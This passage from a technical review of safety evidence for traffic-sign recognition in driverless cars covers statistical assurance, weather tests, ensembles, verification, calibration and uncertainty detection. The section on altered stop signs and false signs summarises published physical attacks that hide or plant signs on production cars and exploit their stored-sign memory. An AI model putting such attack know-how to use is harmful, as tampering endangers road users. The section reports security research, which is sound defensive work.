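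A single miss greatly increases the number of encounters needed. Zhao and colleagues' method also uses a floor, the lowest achievable failure rate. With a floor of 1 in a billion (an invented figure) and a prior confidence of 90%, one miss raises the requirement in the table from 7,500 encounters to about 123,000. The ordinary calculation requires 47,000 after one miss. The increase under Zhao and colleagues' method is larger because the assessor had mostly believed that the recogniser hardly ever fails, and a miss is strong evidence against that belief.

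The number of further successes needed after a failure also depends on whether the log records the type of failure. Salako and Muhammad compare logs that distinguish false alarms from missed alarms with logs that record only "failure". If no failures occur, both kinds of log support the same claim. In an example with one failure after about 900 billion successes, an assessor using the log without types would expect confidence to return after roughly a thousandth of the further successes needed with the detailed log. Without evidence that both types of error have some minimum rate, no number of successes restores confidence. A developer should therefore record whether the system missed a real stop sign or detected one that wasn't there. If the records are already incomplete, the assessor can calculate the result for every possible combination of error types and use the worst.

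Salako and Muhammad also relax the assumption that successive trials are independent. In their example, if the assessor has any doubt about independence, confidence first rises with a run of successes and then falls, eventually towards zero. A very long run without failures could mean that the recogniser is excellent or that the car happened to spend months in easy conditions, and more driving in the same conditions can't distinguish between the two.

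### New roads and new software

The calculations so far treat the miss rate as fixed, but it can change when the car moves to another city or receives an update. Zhao and colleagues let the assessor carry over earlier evidence in proportion to the confidence, φ, that the new version is no worse than the old one. Suppose the old version drove 69 million miles without a death, enough to support the claim that it is at least as safe as human drivers. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further driving. At 99% confidence it needs about 19 million miles, and at 80% about 170 million, more than the old version needed. The 170 million figure is so high because the assessor has strong prior evidence about the old version but knows only that the new one is probably no worse.

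*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) applies similar reasoning to a car that moves from winter to summer driving with the same software. In its numerical example, adverse conditions make up 14% of winter scenarios and 9% of summer ones, and the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no worse. A thousand winter scenarios without a failure then replace about 120 summer ones. Further winter driving adds less and less, because it can't remove the doubt about whether the seasons are comparable. That doubt could be justified for signs, because although summer has fewer dark hours, a car might pass more roadworks.

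They leave software updates to future work. A retrained recogniser is a harder case because an update can break several assumptions at once. The miss rate may change, so encounters from before and after the update can no longer be treated as one series. If the miss rate falls for some signs and rises for others, no single φ describes the change. The developers may also have trained the new version on the signs that the old one missed, which would make a repeat of the old test too easy.

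Replaying recorded approaches through the new software is probably the best remedy. Betschinske and colleagues describe this as common practice in the industry, and it suits sign recognition because a sign looks much the same however the car responds to it. Thirty thousand stored encounters could give each version a result within days. The developer would have to keep those recordings out of training and add new ones regularly, because repeatedly using the same recordings to choose between versions gradually makes them a less reliable test. A new or repositioned camera changes the images, so the developer would then have to collect the encounters again on the road.

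## Controlled experiments on weather, damaged signs and tampering

When a recogniser misses a stop sign on a rainy night, the recording rarely shows whether the rain, the darkness or the worn paint caused the miss. Engineers can find out by changing one condition and keeping everything else the same. Such an experiment measures how sensitive the recogniser is to that condition, but how often a car will miss signs in service also depends on how often it meets the condition.

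### Rain, fog and darkness

In *CURE-TSR*, Temel, Kwon and colleagues (2017) cropped pictures of 14 types of sign from Belgian street videos. They used visual-effects software to add rain, snow, haze, darkness and eight other disturbances, each at five levels. They trained several simple classifiers, including a small neural network, on 7,292 clear pictures and tested them on 3,334 pictures for each disturbance and level.

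At the highest level, blur and overexposure (the nearest thing to glare) cut every classifier's accuracy by at least 27%. Darkening reduced accuracy by a few per cent at most, because the software rescaled each picture's brightness before classifying it. Most classifiers lost more accuracy going from clear pictures to the lightest rain than at any later step up in rain level.

Classifying cropped pictures doesn't test whether a system can find a sign, so the group repeated the exercise on whole video frames. *Challenging Environments for Traffic Sign Detection* (Temel, Alshawi and colleagues, 2019) tested the four best entries from a 2017 competition on CURE-TSD, a dataset of 49 real and 49 simulated video sequences. Across all conditions, the best entry found 32% of the signs (its recall), and 55% of its detections were correct (its precision). Severe conditions lowered recall by an average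 of 28 percentage points and precision by 17. These figures count every sign in every frame, including tiny distant ones, so a recall of 32% doesn't mean that a car would miss two signs in three.

The researchers set the levels by eye. Level 1 leaves signs as visible to a person as before, while level 5 makes small and distant ones nearly impossible to see. A human driver would probably also fail at level 5, and the car's best response is to slow down. The early loss in rain is more worrying, because a person could still have read those signs.

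Later detectors did better on the same material. *DFR-TSD* (2020) describes a detector that enhances the image before looking for signs. At level 3, it found about 72% of signs in rain and 58% in haze, and about 90% of its detections were correct. However, a detector developed on one program's artificial rain may partly learn what that program's rain looks like.

More recent work suggests that weather makes signs harder to detect to a greater degree than larger objects. *Object detection in adverse weather conditions for autonomous vehicles using Instruct Pix2Pix* (2025) reports scores for a detector trained partly on pictures in which an image-editing model had changed the weather. The class names match those of CARLA, a driving simulator, so the test pictures were probably simulated.

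| Conditions | Score for signs | Score for vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.338 | 0.576 |
| Fog | 0.140 | 0.558 |
| Snow | 0.106 | 0.480 |
| Night | 0.100 | 0.382 |
| Rain | 0.076 | 0.498 |

Fog cut the score for signs by 59% and the score for vehicles by 3%, so an average over all kinds of object can hide a serious weakness with signs. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) gives such averages for several widely used detectors. Fog caused no measurable loss in one small model, rain cut scores by 24–35%, and one model's score fell by 53% at night. A developer who had only these averages might allow a car to drive in fog without checking whether it can detect a stop sign there.

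The large losses at night also seem to conflict with the small effect of darkening in CURE-TSR, probably in part because a dimmed daytime picture lacks the headlight glare, sensor noise and motion blur of a real night. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a test with real dark and bright pictures of the ten most common signs in the German benchmark. Ordinary classifiers reached only about 50% accuracy when the brightness changed, whereas models exceed 98% on the benchmark's usual test. Training with a learned model of how brightness alters a picture improved accuracy by 10–20%.

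Experimenters can also lose the hardest conditions when they clean their data. An Indian night-time dataset leaves out frames with severe glare or motion blur. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) trained a recogniser on that dataset, then tested the recogniser on every frame of continuous video, including a rain recording of 12,247 frames. A driverless car has to process the bad frames too, so a test on continuous video is better evidence than one on selected pictures.

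### Faded, dirty and partly hidden signs

The disturbances in CURE-TSR alter the whole picture, while wear and dirt on a real sign alter only the sign. The dataset's closest substitute for fading is removing colour, which lowered the accuracy of classifiers that use colour by at least 10% and hardly affected those that use only brightness. Real fading also removes contrast, so its effect could be larger. The dirt in the dataset is on the camera lens, and adding more of it didn't always lower accuracy because it didn't always cover the sign.

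Testers could easily run a direct experiment on fading by mounting a new stop sign on a post, recording several approaches, and then replacing it with worn signs that a road authority has taken down. For hidden signs, they could cover a measured share of the surface with branches, since the share is hard to judge afterwards. Lazar and colleagues trained a model on human labels to estimate how much of a sign is hidden. It found 92% of the signs that were at least partly hidden, but put only 36% of those labelled three-quarters hidden in the right category. They attribute this partly to the labels being subjective.

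The separate estimate of readability was better, though 11% of the signs it marked as readable were unreadable. A car that relied on it would sometimes try to read a sign it should have treated as unreadable.

### Signs from another country

Lazar and colleagues also tested a detector outside the region where it was trained. They trained it on recordings from 14 European countries, where its average precision was 0.55, and then ran it unchanged on Qualcomm's recordings from more than 60 countries, where its average precision fell to 0.38. Further training on Qualcomm's data raised it to 0.65. Both datasets used the same sensor configuration, so a different camera can't explain the fall. But the roads, weather and mix of signs also differed between the datasets, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of foreign sign designs.

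Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving*, built a stricter test from more than a million pictures in 454 categories. Before testing a model on one country's dataset, they removed that dataset and all other pictures from the same region from the training data. CLIP, a model that learned to match pictures with written descriptions, performed strongly on both unfamiliar regions and rare signs. The collection also includes a test using pictures smaller than 30 by 30 pixels, roughly the size of a distant roadworks sign in a camera image.

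The *Beyond Benchmarks* videos include familiar signs with unusual shapes and lettering, and signs outside the recogniser's 41 classes. A recogniser may identify the first group correctly, as it would need to do with Sweden's yellow speed-limit signs. The best it can do with the second group is report nothing or report that the sign is unknown.

### Altered stop signs and production cars

Unlike the experiments described so far, the next two tested deliberate attempts to make the recogniser fail. In 2018, researchers showed that stickers on a stop sign could prevent research models from recognising it. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful attack with altered signs on a commercial system in real driving.

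In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested how far such results carry over to cars on sale. They rebuilt three published methods for hiding signs, including the one from 2018. That method had succeeded in 63.5% of tests against the model it was designed for, but in only 18.9% against other models. The three methods averaged 51.6% against other models.

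The test cars were four popular models from 2023 and 2024. Two could recognise stop signs and three could recognise a 25 mph limit, which gave five combinations of car and sign. The researchers designed each of the three alterations against two research models, which brought the total to 30 combinations. They tested each one three times on a rooftop car park on sunny afternoons. In all five combinations of car and sign, the car recognised the unaltered sign.

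Two of the 30 combinations hid the sign in all three runs, and the other 28 never did. Both successes hid the stop sign from the same car, which still recognised the altered speed-limit signs. The method with the best published record didn't work on any of the cars. The overall success rate was 6.67%, about an eighth of the published average.

This is good evidence that success against research models doesn't predict success against a particular production car, but weaker evidence that the cars are safe from tampering. Three failures in a row are compatible with an alteration that works up to 63% of the time. The cars also drove at only 5 mph. The last 50 metres take 22 seconds at that speed but less than 4 seconds at 50 km/h, which gives the recogniser far fewer chances to read the sign.

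The number of chances a car has to recognise a sign matters because three of the four cars stored a sign in memory after detecting it once. Wang and colleagues showed a stationary car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. The three cars still displayed the sign at the appropriate point. To hide a sign from such a car, an alteration has to work whenever the car might otherwise recognise it.

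### False signs, adverts and screens

The same memory makes a car more vulnerable to false signs, because one mistaken detection is enough. Suppose an altered sign causes the recogniser to make an error with probability q at each of n independent moments. The chance of hiding a real sign at all n moments is qⁿ, while the chance of making a false one appear at least once is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. If q is 0.5 and n is 5, these chances are 3% and 97%. Successive moments aren't really independent, but hiding a real sign is still harder than making a false one appear.

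Later tests on production cars fit this pattern. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that false signs, a 5 km/h limit and a children-crossing warning, appeared on the cars' displays in 97% of runs, with ten passes per scenario. The experimenters again worked on a sunny afternoon. After every pass, they moved the car away and made sure its memory was clear so that an earlier detection couldn't cause the next one. A driver on a fast road will ignore a 5 km/h limit on the dashboard, but an ADS might brake. A map would be little help in catching a false roadworks limit, because a genuine new one would be missing from it too.

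An ordinary-looking advert can cause a similar error. *Rogue Signs* (2018) describes experiments in which researchers altered adverts and logos so that research models classified them as traffic signs. In one example, the recogniser had rejected the unaltered picture because its confidence was low.

Signs can also appear without any tampering, for example when an advertising screen shows a stop sign or a lorry carries a picture of a speed limit. The memory test suggests that if a production car mistakes the picture for a real sign, a one-second view may be enough for it to keep the sign in memory until it has driven past. Lidar may help with screens and plain printed pictures, since these lack the reflective coating of real signs, but a discarded roadworks sign in the back of a lorry has the coating too. A useful test would present the same sign on a post, a screen and a moving vehicle, and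 record whether the car brakes each time.

### Three models with weighted votes

If one model misreads a sign, another may read it correctly. Gao and colleagues tested this with three neural networks (AlexNet, VGG16 and EfficientNetB0) on pictures from the German benchmark.

They first listed eight ways a recogniser can fail, including late results, a blocked camera and a cyberattack, then concentrated on misclassification. They gave each possible confusion a severity level of 0, 1 or 2, worth 0, 1 or 10 points. A model's risk is the average number of points per picture, and its safety score is 1 / (1 + risk). EfficientNetB0, for example, made 17 severe and 27 minor errors on about 6,315 pictures. Its risk was (17 × 10 + 27) / 6,315, or 0.031, and its safety score was about 97%.

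Each model produces a probability for every class. Gao and colleagues multiplied each model's probabilities by a weight that was larger for models with lower risk, added the results for each class and chose the class with the highest total. They calculated the weights from half of the test pictures and evaluated the combined predictions on the other half. The weights were 0.573 for EfficientNetB0, 0.301 for VGG16 and 0.126 for AlexNet.

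| System | Accuracy | Severe errors | Minor errors | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 94.17% | 45 | 155 | 91.26% |
| VGG16 | 97.37% | 20 | 62 | 96.02% |
| EfficientNetB0 | 98.13% | 17 | 27 | 96.98% |
| Simple majority | 97.88% | 17 | 56 | 96.69% |
| Weighted probabilities | 98.40% | 11 | 24 | 97.92% |

Weighted voting reduced severe errors from 17 to 11, while a simple majority vote was slightly less accurate than the best single model. The reduction is encouraging but uncertain. When the researchers divided the test pictures differently for another experiment, weighted voting made 14 severe errors and EfficientNetB0 made 16. The benchmark has 30 pictures of each sign, so one difficult sign could account for either difference.

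Gao and colleagues give 0 severity points for mistaking a stop sign for a general danger sign, although a driverless car that made this mistake might not stop. A developer using the method would have to revise the severity table to match the car's actual behaviour, which would change the weights.

If the three models' errors were independent, at least two models would be wrong on about 0.3% of the pictures, or 19 of them. Majority voting, which can fail only when at least two models are wrong, failed on 2.1%, or about 134 pictures. The models therefore failed together at least seven times as often as they would if their errors were independent. One cause is probably that all three learned from the same training pictures, which may lead them to make the same mistakes. Some pictures are also too blurred for any model to read, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. To measure them,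 researchers would have to train the models on different collections and repeat the test.

Gao and colleagues also applied small pixel changes computed to cause errors. With the stronger of their two methods and the smaller changes, accuracy fell from 98% to 55% for EfficientNetB0 and from 98% to 62% for weighted voting. Voting reduced the number of severe errors from 118 to 48, but recognition remained unreliable.

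### What a formal proof covers

Tests with computed pixel changes can find a picture that causes an error, but they can't show that no such picture exists. Formal verification of a neural network can show this for a stated range of changes. Let x be a picture that the network f classifies as a stop sign, and let ε be the largest permitted change to any pixel. Verification means proving that f(x′) = f(x) for every picture x′ whose pixels each differ from those of x by at most ε.

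One common method calculates, layer by layer, the lowest and highest values each part of the network could produce for any permitted picture. If the lowest possible score for "stop" is above the highest for every other class, the answer can't change. If the ranges overlap, the result is undecided, because the calculated ranges are usually wider than the real ones. More exact methods can settle some of these cases but take much more computing time.

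If any change within a given range makes a model misclassify a picture, no verifier can prove that the model classifies that picture correctly throughout the range. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, EfficientNetB0 classified only 55% of the pictures correctly after changes of up to 0.03, so a verifier could prove correctness throughout that range for at most 55% of them.

If pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness), a change of 0.03 is about 8 of the 255 steps in an ordinary digital picture. That may be enough to cover slight camera noise. A white sticker on a red sign changes only a few pixels, but by almost the full range from 0 to 1, so the proof doesn't apply to it. Rain can also cause changes larger than 0.03, because drops blur and shift edges, and pixels at the border between white lettering and a red background then change a great deal.

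Engineers can define other ranges, such as every brightness between half and full, or every patch up to a certain size. The proof is relevant only as far as the defined range matches real conditions. A proof about rain, for example, would cover the formula used to describe rain, which real drops on a windscreen may not follow.

Each proof also covers only one picture and small changes to it, so proofs for 1,000 stop-sign pictures don't cover a stop sign at the next junction. A proof can hold even when the classification is wrong, since a network can classify a 60 limit as 120 throughout the permitted range of changes. In a safety case, formal verification could support a narrow claim about camera noise, but claims about weather and damaged signs need other evidence.

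### Simulation and test tracks

Simulation lets engineers repeat the same approach to a stop sign in a hundred intensities of rain. Hodge and colleagues point out that the test is valid only if the simulator represents the real world accurately, but they also cite work in which a crude simulator exposed faults in a robot's navigation software. An error in even an imperfect simulation gives engineers something to investigate on the road, whereas a success is evidence about the real car only if the simulator reproduces whatever would make the real recogniser fail.

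Simulated pictures can be useful for training without meeting this standard. In CURE-TSR, adding them to the training data improved accuracy on real pictures in 72 of 84 combinations of classifier and disturbance. The average gain ranged from 0.2 to 2.9 percentage points, depending on the classifier. These gains don't establish that an error rate measured on simulated pictures would match the rate on real ones. Comparing the real and simulated videos in CURE-TSD can't establish this either, because they show different streets.

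For a direct comparison, engineers record real approaches to signs, rebuild each one in the simulator with the same sign, distances, speed and light, and run the same recogniser on both versions. They should compare the results pair by pair. Suppose the recogniser misses 20 signs in 1,000 real approaches and 20 in the simulated copies. If 18 of the misses occur at the same signs, the simulator probably reproduces the main causes. If only one does, the equal totals are a coincidence, and the simulator would be a poor guide to which signs the car will miss. Engineers can also compare the distance at which the recogniser first reads each sign, which may reveal a difference before it misses any signs.

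If the simulator shows 5 misses where the road shows 20, the developer can't use the simulated miss rate in the safety case. Multiplying it by four might be reasonable for similar roads and weather if there are enough pairs to support that factor, but it would be a guess for fog thicker than any in the recordings. If the results agree in dry weather but differ in rain, the developer has to limit the claim from simulation to dry weather and use real tests for the rest.

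On a test track, the camera, windscreen and software are real, and engineers control the sign. They can put up a temporary 60 km/h limit that isn't on the map, spray water over the road and check whether the car slows in time. They can't run nearly as many tests as in simulation, and artificial spray may not resemble natural rain. Track tests therefore suit conditions that the simulator reproduces badly and those in which simulated tests have already produced errors. Test speeds should match those in the ODD, and if the car stores signs it has read, testers have to clear its memory between runs. Otherwise the car may stop at a covered sign because it read the sign on an earlier pass.

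## Whether the model can tell when it does not know

Faded, foreign and altered signs would be less dangerous if the recogniser could signal when its answer was uncertain, because the car could then slow down or look for confirmation. Most recognisers already attach a number to each answer, such as "stop, 0.98". This number only measures how well "stop" fits compared with the other signs on the recogniser's list, so it should not be read as a 98% chance of being right.

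### Scores and fixed lists

A classifier first gives each class k a raw score z_k. A formula called softmax then turns these scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

p_k = e^(z_k) / Σ_j e^(z_j).

If the raw scores for "limit 60", "limit 80" and "stop" are 6, 2 and 1, the softmax score for "limit 60" is 0.98. Raw scores of −4, −8 and −9 give the same result, because softmax uses only the differences between them. A picture that matches every class badly can therefore produce a high score for the class it matches least badly.

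A recogniser's scores must add up to 1 across the signs it was trained on, so it always gives an unknown sign a known name. A recogniser trained only on the limits 30, 60 and 90 has to give a 40 sign one of those labels, and may do so with a high score. *OpenOOD* (2022), a benchmark for detecting unfamiliar inputs, describes this as a general weakness of models trained on a fixed list of categories.

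### Calibration

A score is calibrated if answers with a score of 0.8 are right 80% of the time. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), which is about robot control, gives the condition as

P(Y = 1 | C = c) = c for every c between 0 and 1,

where C is the reported confidence and Y is 1 for a success. For a sign recogniser, a success is a correct reading.

Suppose a recogniser gives 900 test signs an average score of 0.99 and reads 880 of them correctly. It gives another 100 signs an average score of 0.70 and reads 50 correctly. The gap between score and accuracy is 1.2 percentage points in the first group and 20 in the second. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps weighted by group size, which is 3.1 points.

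Engineers can often reduce this error by temperature scaling, dividing all raw scores by a number T before applying softmax. They choose T using separate labelled data. With T = 2, the 0.98 in the softmax example falls to 0.82. The ranking of the classes stays the same, so a wrong answer remains wrong but has a lower score.

Calibration alone doesn't identify which readings are likely to be wrong. A recogniser that is right 95% of the time could give every sign a confidence of 0.95 and be perfectly calibrated. A recogniser calibrated on dry days may also be badly overconfident in fog.

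### Ensembles and dropout

An ensemble is a group of models that do the same task. Meding, Bodin and colleagues (*You can have your ensemble and run it too*, 2023) trained five networks on the same signs from different random starting values and averaged their scores. Such networks usually agree on familiar signs. Nothing in their training makes them agree on unfamiliar ones, so the average tends to spread over several classes. The usual measure of this spread is entropy, H = −Σ p_k ln p_k, where p_k is the average score for class k. It is 0 when one class has the whole score and 3.8 when 43 classes share it equally.

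Dropout sampling uses a single network to imitate an ensemble. It switches off a random share of the network's units, 20% in this experiment, each time the network processes a picture. Another way to save computing time is to train five networks but run them in turn, one per frame. Meding and colleagues compared these methods on about 30,000 signs from several European countries, using 11 frames of each sign recorded over two-thirds of a second.

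| Method | Accuracy, all signs | Accuracy, rare signs |
|---|---|---|
| One network, one frame | 94.85% | 87.42% |
| One network, 11 frames | 97.34% | 87.70% |
| Dropout, 11 frames | 97.10% | 85.52% |
| Five networks on every frame | 97.64% | 89.41% |
| Five networks in turn | 97.60% | 89.53% |

For signs in general, extra frames helped far more than extra networks. For rare signs, extra networks helped more, although only 625 of the signs were rare and the results varied between training runs. One would expect this pattern if errors on common signs come mostly from poor images and errors on rare signs come mostly from gaps in training (epistemic uncertainty).

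Averaging over frames made calibration worse. The single network's expected calibration error rose from 0.21 to 2.88 percentage points, probably because averaging lowered its scores while its accuracy improved. The temperature was chosen using single frames. A developer should calibrate on whole encounters with a sign, since the car acts on those.

The group also tested signs outside the recogniser's list, such as destination signs and rare special signs. They set an entropy threshold on half of the sequences and tested it on the other half. The five networks detected 92% of the unknown signs. The published figures imply that they also flagged about 8% of the known signs, and that about a third of the test signs were unknown. A single network did almost as well after temperature scaling. Destination signs look quite different from speed limits, so an unfamiliar roadworks limit would probably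 be harder to detect.

### Detectors for unfamiliar signs

An entropy threshold is one kind of out-of-distribution detector. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) describes an even simpler one, which flags a picture if its highest softmax score is too low. This works only if unknown signs get low scores, but the survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) notes that manipulated pictures in particular can get high scores.

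Other detectors use the network's internal description of a picture. *Metric Learning for Novelty and Anomaly Detection* (2018) trained a network to place pictures of the same sign close together, so that a picture far from every group counts as unfamiliar. It treated 50% of the classes in a set of Chinese signs as known, used 20% as examples of unknown signs during training, and held back 30% until the test. The training examples of unknown signs improved detection only slightly, which suggests that adding an "other" class would not solve the problem.

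Developers can also check a recogniser's answers against the known design of signs. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection with Markov Logic Networks* (2025) describes separate networks that identify a German sign's class, colour and shape. A detector then checks whether the three answers fit rules such as "a stop sign is red and octagonal". In random pairs of one familiar and one unfamiliar picture, the basic version rated the unfamiliar one as more suspicious over 86% of the time. It could catch an advert that the recogniser took for a stop sign if the advert's colour or shape was wrong, but an ordinary round speed-limit sign with an unfamiliar number would satisfy the rules.

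### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers instead of a single one. *Conformal Predictions for Probabilistically Robust Scalable Machine Learning Classification* (2024) sets out the usual procedure. Developers take n labelled pictures that they did not use for training and calculate a nonconformity score for each, for example 1 minus the softmax score of the correct class. They then choose an acceptable error rate ε and use the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − ε)⌉-th smallest score as the cutoff.

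With 999 pictures and an ε of 1%, the threshold is the 990th smallest score. If that is 0.85, the recogniser reports every class with a softmax score of at least 0.15 (1 − 0.85). If a blurred roadworks sign gets 0.55 for "limit 60" and 0.40 for "limit 80", it reports both, and the car can obey the lower limit.

The method guarantees that P(y ∈ C(x)) ≥ 1 − ε, where y is the correct class and C(x) is the reported set. It works with any classifier, although a poor one produces larger sets. The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that reordering the calibration pictures and the new picture wouldn't change their joint probability. *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) calls this a key requirement. A new picture drawn at random from the same collection satisfies it, but one from a new country probably doesn't.

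The guarantee also applies only on average, so it can hold overall while the error rate on wet nights is much higher. There is no guarantee for an unknown sign, because the correct answer isn't on the list. The set may be empty, which would be a useful warning, but it may also contain one confident wrong answer.

Boursinos and Koutsoukos (2021), in *Improving Prediction Confidence in Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, tested the method on the German benchmark with a target error rate of 1.7%. The error rate matched the target on randomly selected frames but was 5.6% on complete approaches to signs. They attribute the difference to successive frames being related, which breaks the method's assumption that frames are independent. Leakage is another likely cause, because the random frames came from approaches that also supplied training pictures.

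In a further test, the system waited until it had produced the same single answer for several frames in a row. This lowered the error rate for most settings but delayed the decision, and when the error limit ε was below 0.3%, the system never reached a decision. A limit of 1 error in 10,000 would be 30 times stricter than 0.3%.

### SafeML and shifts in the data

SafeML, first published in 2020, compares recent pictures with the training data. For a feature such as brightness, engineers plot a curve for each set of pictures, showing the share at or below each value, and measure the distance between the two curves. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is the largest vertical gap. If 30% of the training pictures but 80% of the recent ones are darker than some level, this distance is at least 0.5. For a single feature, the Wasserstein distance is the area between the curves.

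The original SafeML method had no rule for how many pictures to compare or how large a distance should raise an alarm. *Keep your Distance* (2022) addresses this problem. SafeML has since gained some official recognition through a mention in DIN SPEC 92005, a German specification on machine-learning uncertainty, but *Q-SafeML* (2025) still describes choosing the alarm threshold as a challenge.

In *Scope Compliance Uncertainty Estimate* (2023), Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues replaced the fixed threshold with a curve that converts distance into an estimated error rate. Their network read 99.6% of ordinary German signs correctly, but only about 64% of a test set with artificial weather added. They fitted the curve on foggy and frosty pictures and found they needed batches of 50. On new pictures with fog and frost, the version using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance rejected 11 batches, all correctly,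 and missed one bad batch. On blurred and out-of-focus pictures, it missed none but wrongly rejected 5 of 13. Another distance measure wrongly rejected 17 of 23.

In this experiment, a batch counted as "bad" only if more than half of its signs were misread, so a batch with 24 errors in 50 was acceptable. The experiment shows that SafeML can detect a collapse in performance, but detecting a rise from 1 error in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 is much harder. Checking signs in batches also works better for conditions that last for several signs, like fog, than for a single unfamiliar sign.

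*Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) adapted the idea to single pictures. The method compares each picture's red, green and blue values with those of training pictures in the class the network chose, and raises an alarm if any colour differs at the 1% significance level. It flagged an 80 limit that the network had read as 120, an error that could be deadly at roadworks. But the researchers concentrated on misread pictures, so they could not measure how often the method raises false alarms in ordinary driving. That rate may be high, since one picture rarely contains the full range of colours in a whole class.

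### Uncertainty wrappers

Kläs and Sembach (2019) introduced uncertainty wrappers at Fraunhofer IESE, a German software-engineering institute, using traffic signs as their example. A wrapper estimates how likely the recogniser is to be wrong, without changing the recogniser itself. The estimate accounts for the recogniser's own limits, the quality of the picture, and whether the car is somewhere the recogniser was built for. For example, a recogniser for German signs would be out of scope if GPS showed that the car was in France.

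A decision tree sorts test cases into groups by conditions that affect picture quality, such as rain and darkness. If the group for rain at dusk contains 1,000 independent cases and 2 errors, the observed error rate is 0.2% and the 95% upper bound is about 0.6%. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (2022) calls such a bound, when justified, a "dependable" estimate.

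Later the car encounters a sign in rain at dusk, and the recogniser reports "limit 80" with a score of 0.99. Instead of that score, the planner uses the 0.6% upper bound on the chance of error. If the developer lets the car accept a higher speed limit only when the bound is below 0.1%, the car must keep to a lower speed or find confirmation. On a dry afternoon, with no errors in 5,000 test cases, the bound would be 0.06% and the car could accept the reading.

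Every sign in a group gets the same bound. An unusual sign seen in rain at dusk gets the same 0.6% as an ordinary sign in those conditions, unless the wrapper measures something that distinguishes them. The groups also have sharp cutoffs, so a slight change in measured rainfall could move the car into a group with a different bound.

In *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (2023), Groß, Kläs and colleagues tested uncertainty wrappers on sequences of ten frames. They added rain, haze, dirt and six other defects to images of German signs, in combinations based on weather records and real street locations. The recogniser misread 7.89% of single frames. Taking the most common answer so far in each sequence reduced the error rate to 5.57% on average and to 3.69% by the tenth frame.

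The wrapper estimates the chance that the current answer is wrong, using factors that include how many frames agree with that answer and how reliable each frame was. For 65.9% of cases, it put that chance at no more than 0.72%, with 99.9% confidence. The estimates matched the observed error rates well, which is good evidence that conditions and agreement between frames provide information that a single frame lacks.

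The claimed confidence is harder to accept. Groß and colleagues calculated the bounds from 392 approaches to signs, and the 28 artificial variants of each approach add no new signs. Even with no errors on 392 independent signs, the data would support a bound no lower than about 1.7% at that confidence level. They also left out the scope check, so the experiment did not test the wrapper on unknown signs.

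*Conformal Prediction and Uncertainty Wrapper* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) compared the two methods. Wrappers gave the most reliable estimates for single answers, a task that conformal prediction wasn't designed for. Combining the two gave the best prediction sets, with sizes that adapted better to the difficulty of the picture. Ensembles offer no comparable statistical guarantee.

Bounds can also differ between signs. *Safe reinforcement learning in uncertain contexts* (2024) calculated bounds on the probability of each class for ten German signs. After 1,000 training pictures, the bounds justified trusting the classifier on at most one of the ten. After 10,000, they justified trusting it on two more, but at least one other sign still had no useful bound. A developer could use such results to decide which signs always need confirmation from a second channel.

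### Vision-language models

Models that process both pictures and text can, in principle, answer "I cannot tell". Fauzan and Surya (2026), in *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?*, tested whether five small models do so, using 1,000 photographs of everyday scenes. They added simulated fog at eight levels of visibility, from 250 metres down to about 2 metres, and asked the models to identify an object from four choices.

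In the thickest fog, the models did no better than guessing. Yet four of the five had an average internal confidence of 0.68 to 0.84, and the confidence they stated in words was 0.61 to 1.00. After accuracy had fallen halfway to chance, visibility would have had to drop to less than one-sixth of its level at that point before their confidence began to give a useful warning, if it ever did.

Giving the models an explicit option to decline worked better. With the wording "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide", the models switched to that answer slightly before their accuracy collapsed. With a plain "I don't know", one of them switched late. A safety function that depends on such wording would need retesting after every prompt change. The models were small, the fog was artificial and the objects weren't signs, so the results warn of a possible risk in cars but can't be used to estimate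 its size.

In *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026), one widely used model answered 2,000 questions about pictures with an average confidence of 0.999 and was right 55.6% of the time. A rule that accepted only confident answers would have accepted all of them. *VL-Calibration* (2026) traces most confident errors to visual hallucination, where the model describes something that isn't in the picture.

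Training a model to state better confidence may not make that confidence depend on the model's analysis. In *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026), researchers varied the written analysis on which a model was supposed to base its confidence in what it saw. The stated confidence barely changed in about 64–73% of cases before calibration training and 70–79% after it. Developers should therefore test statements such as "I am 95% sure this is a 60 sign" like any other output.

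### Rare signs and false alarms

Even a good detector raises mostly false alarms if unknown signs are rare. Suppose it catches 95% of unknown signs and wrongly flags 5% of known ones, and 1 encounter in 10,000 is with an unknown sign. In a million encounters, the car meets 100 unknown signs and the detector catches 95. It also flags 49,995 of the 999,900 known signs, which is about 526 false alarms for each correct one.

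A car that passes 100 signs a day would have five false alarms a day and a true one every three and a half months. At the rates implied by Meding and colleagues' experiment, there would be about 900 false alarms for every true one. Their detector looked much better in the test because a third of the signs were unknown. For half of all alarms to be true while still catching 95% of unknown signs, a detector could wrongly flag only about 1 known sign in 10,500.

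Some of these false alarms are useful. A known sign may trigger the detector because it is faded or half hidden, and the recogniser is then more likely to misread it. Meding and colleagues saw ambiguous known signs raise alarms. A developer should record how often the recogniser misread known signs that raised alarms, rather than count all such alarms as waste.

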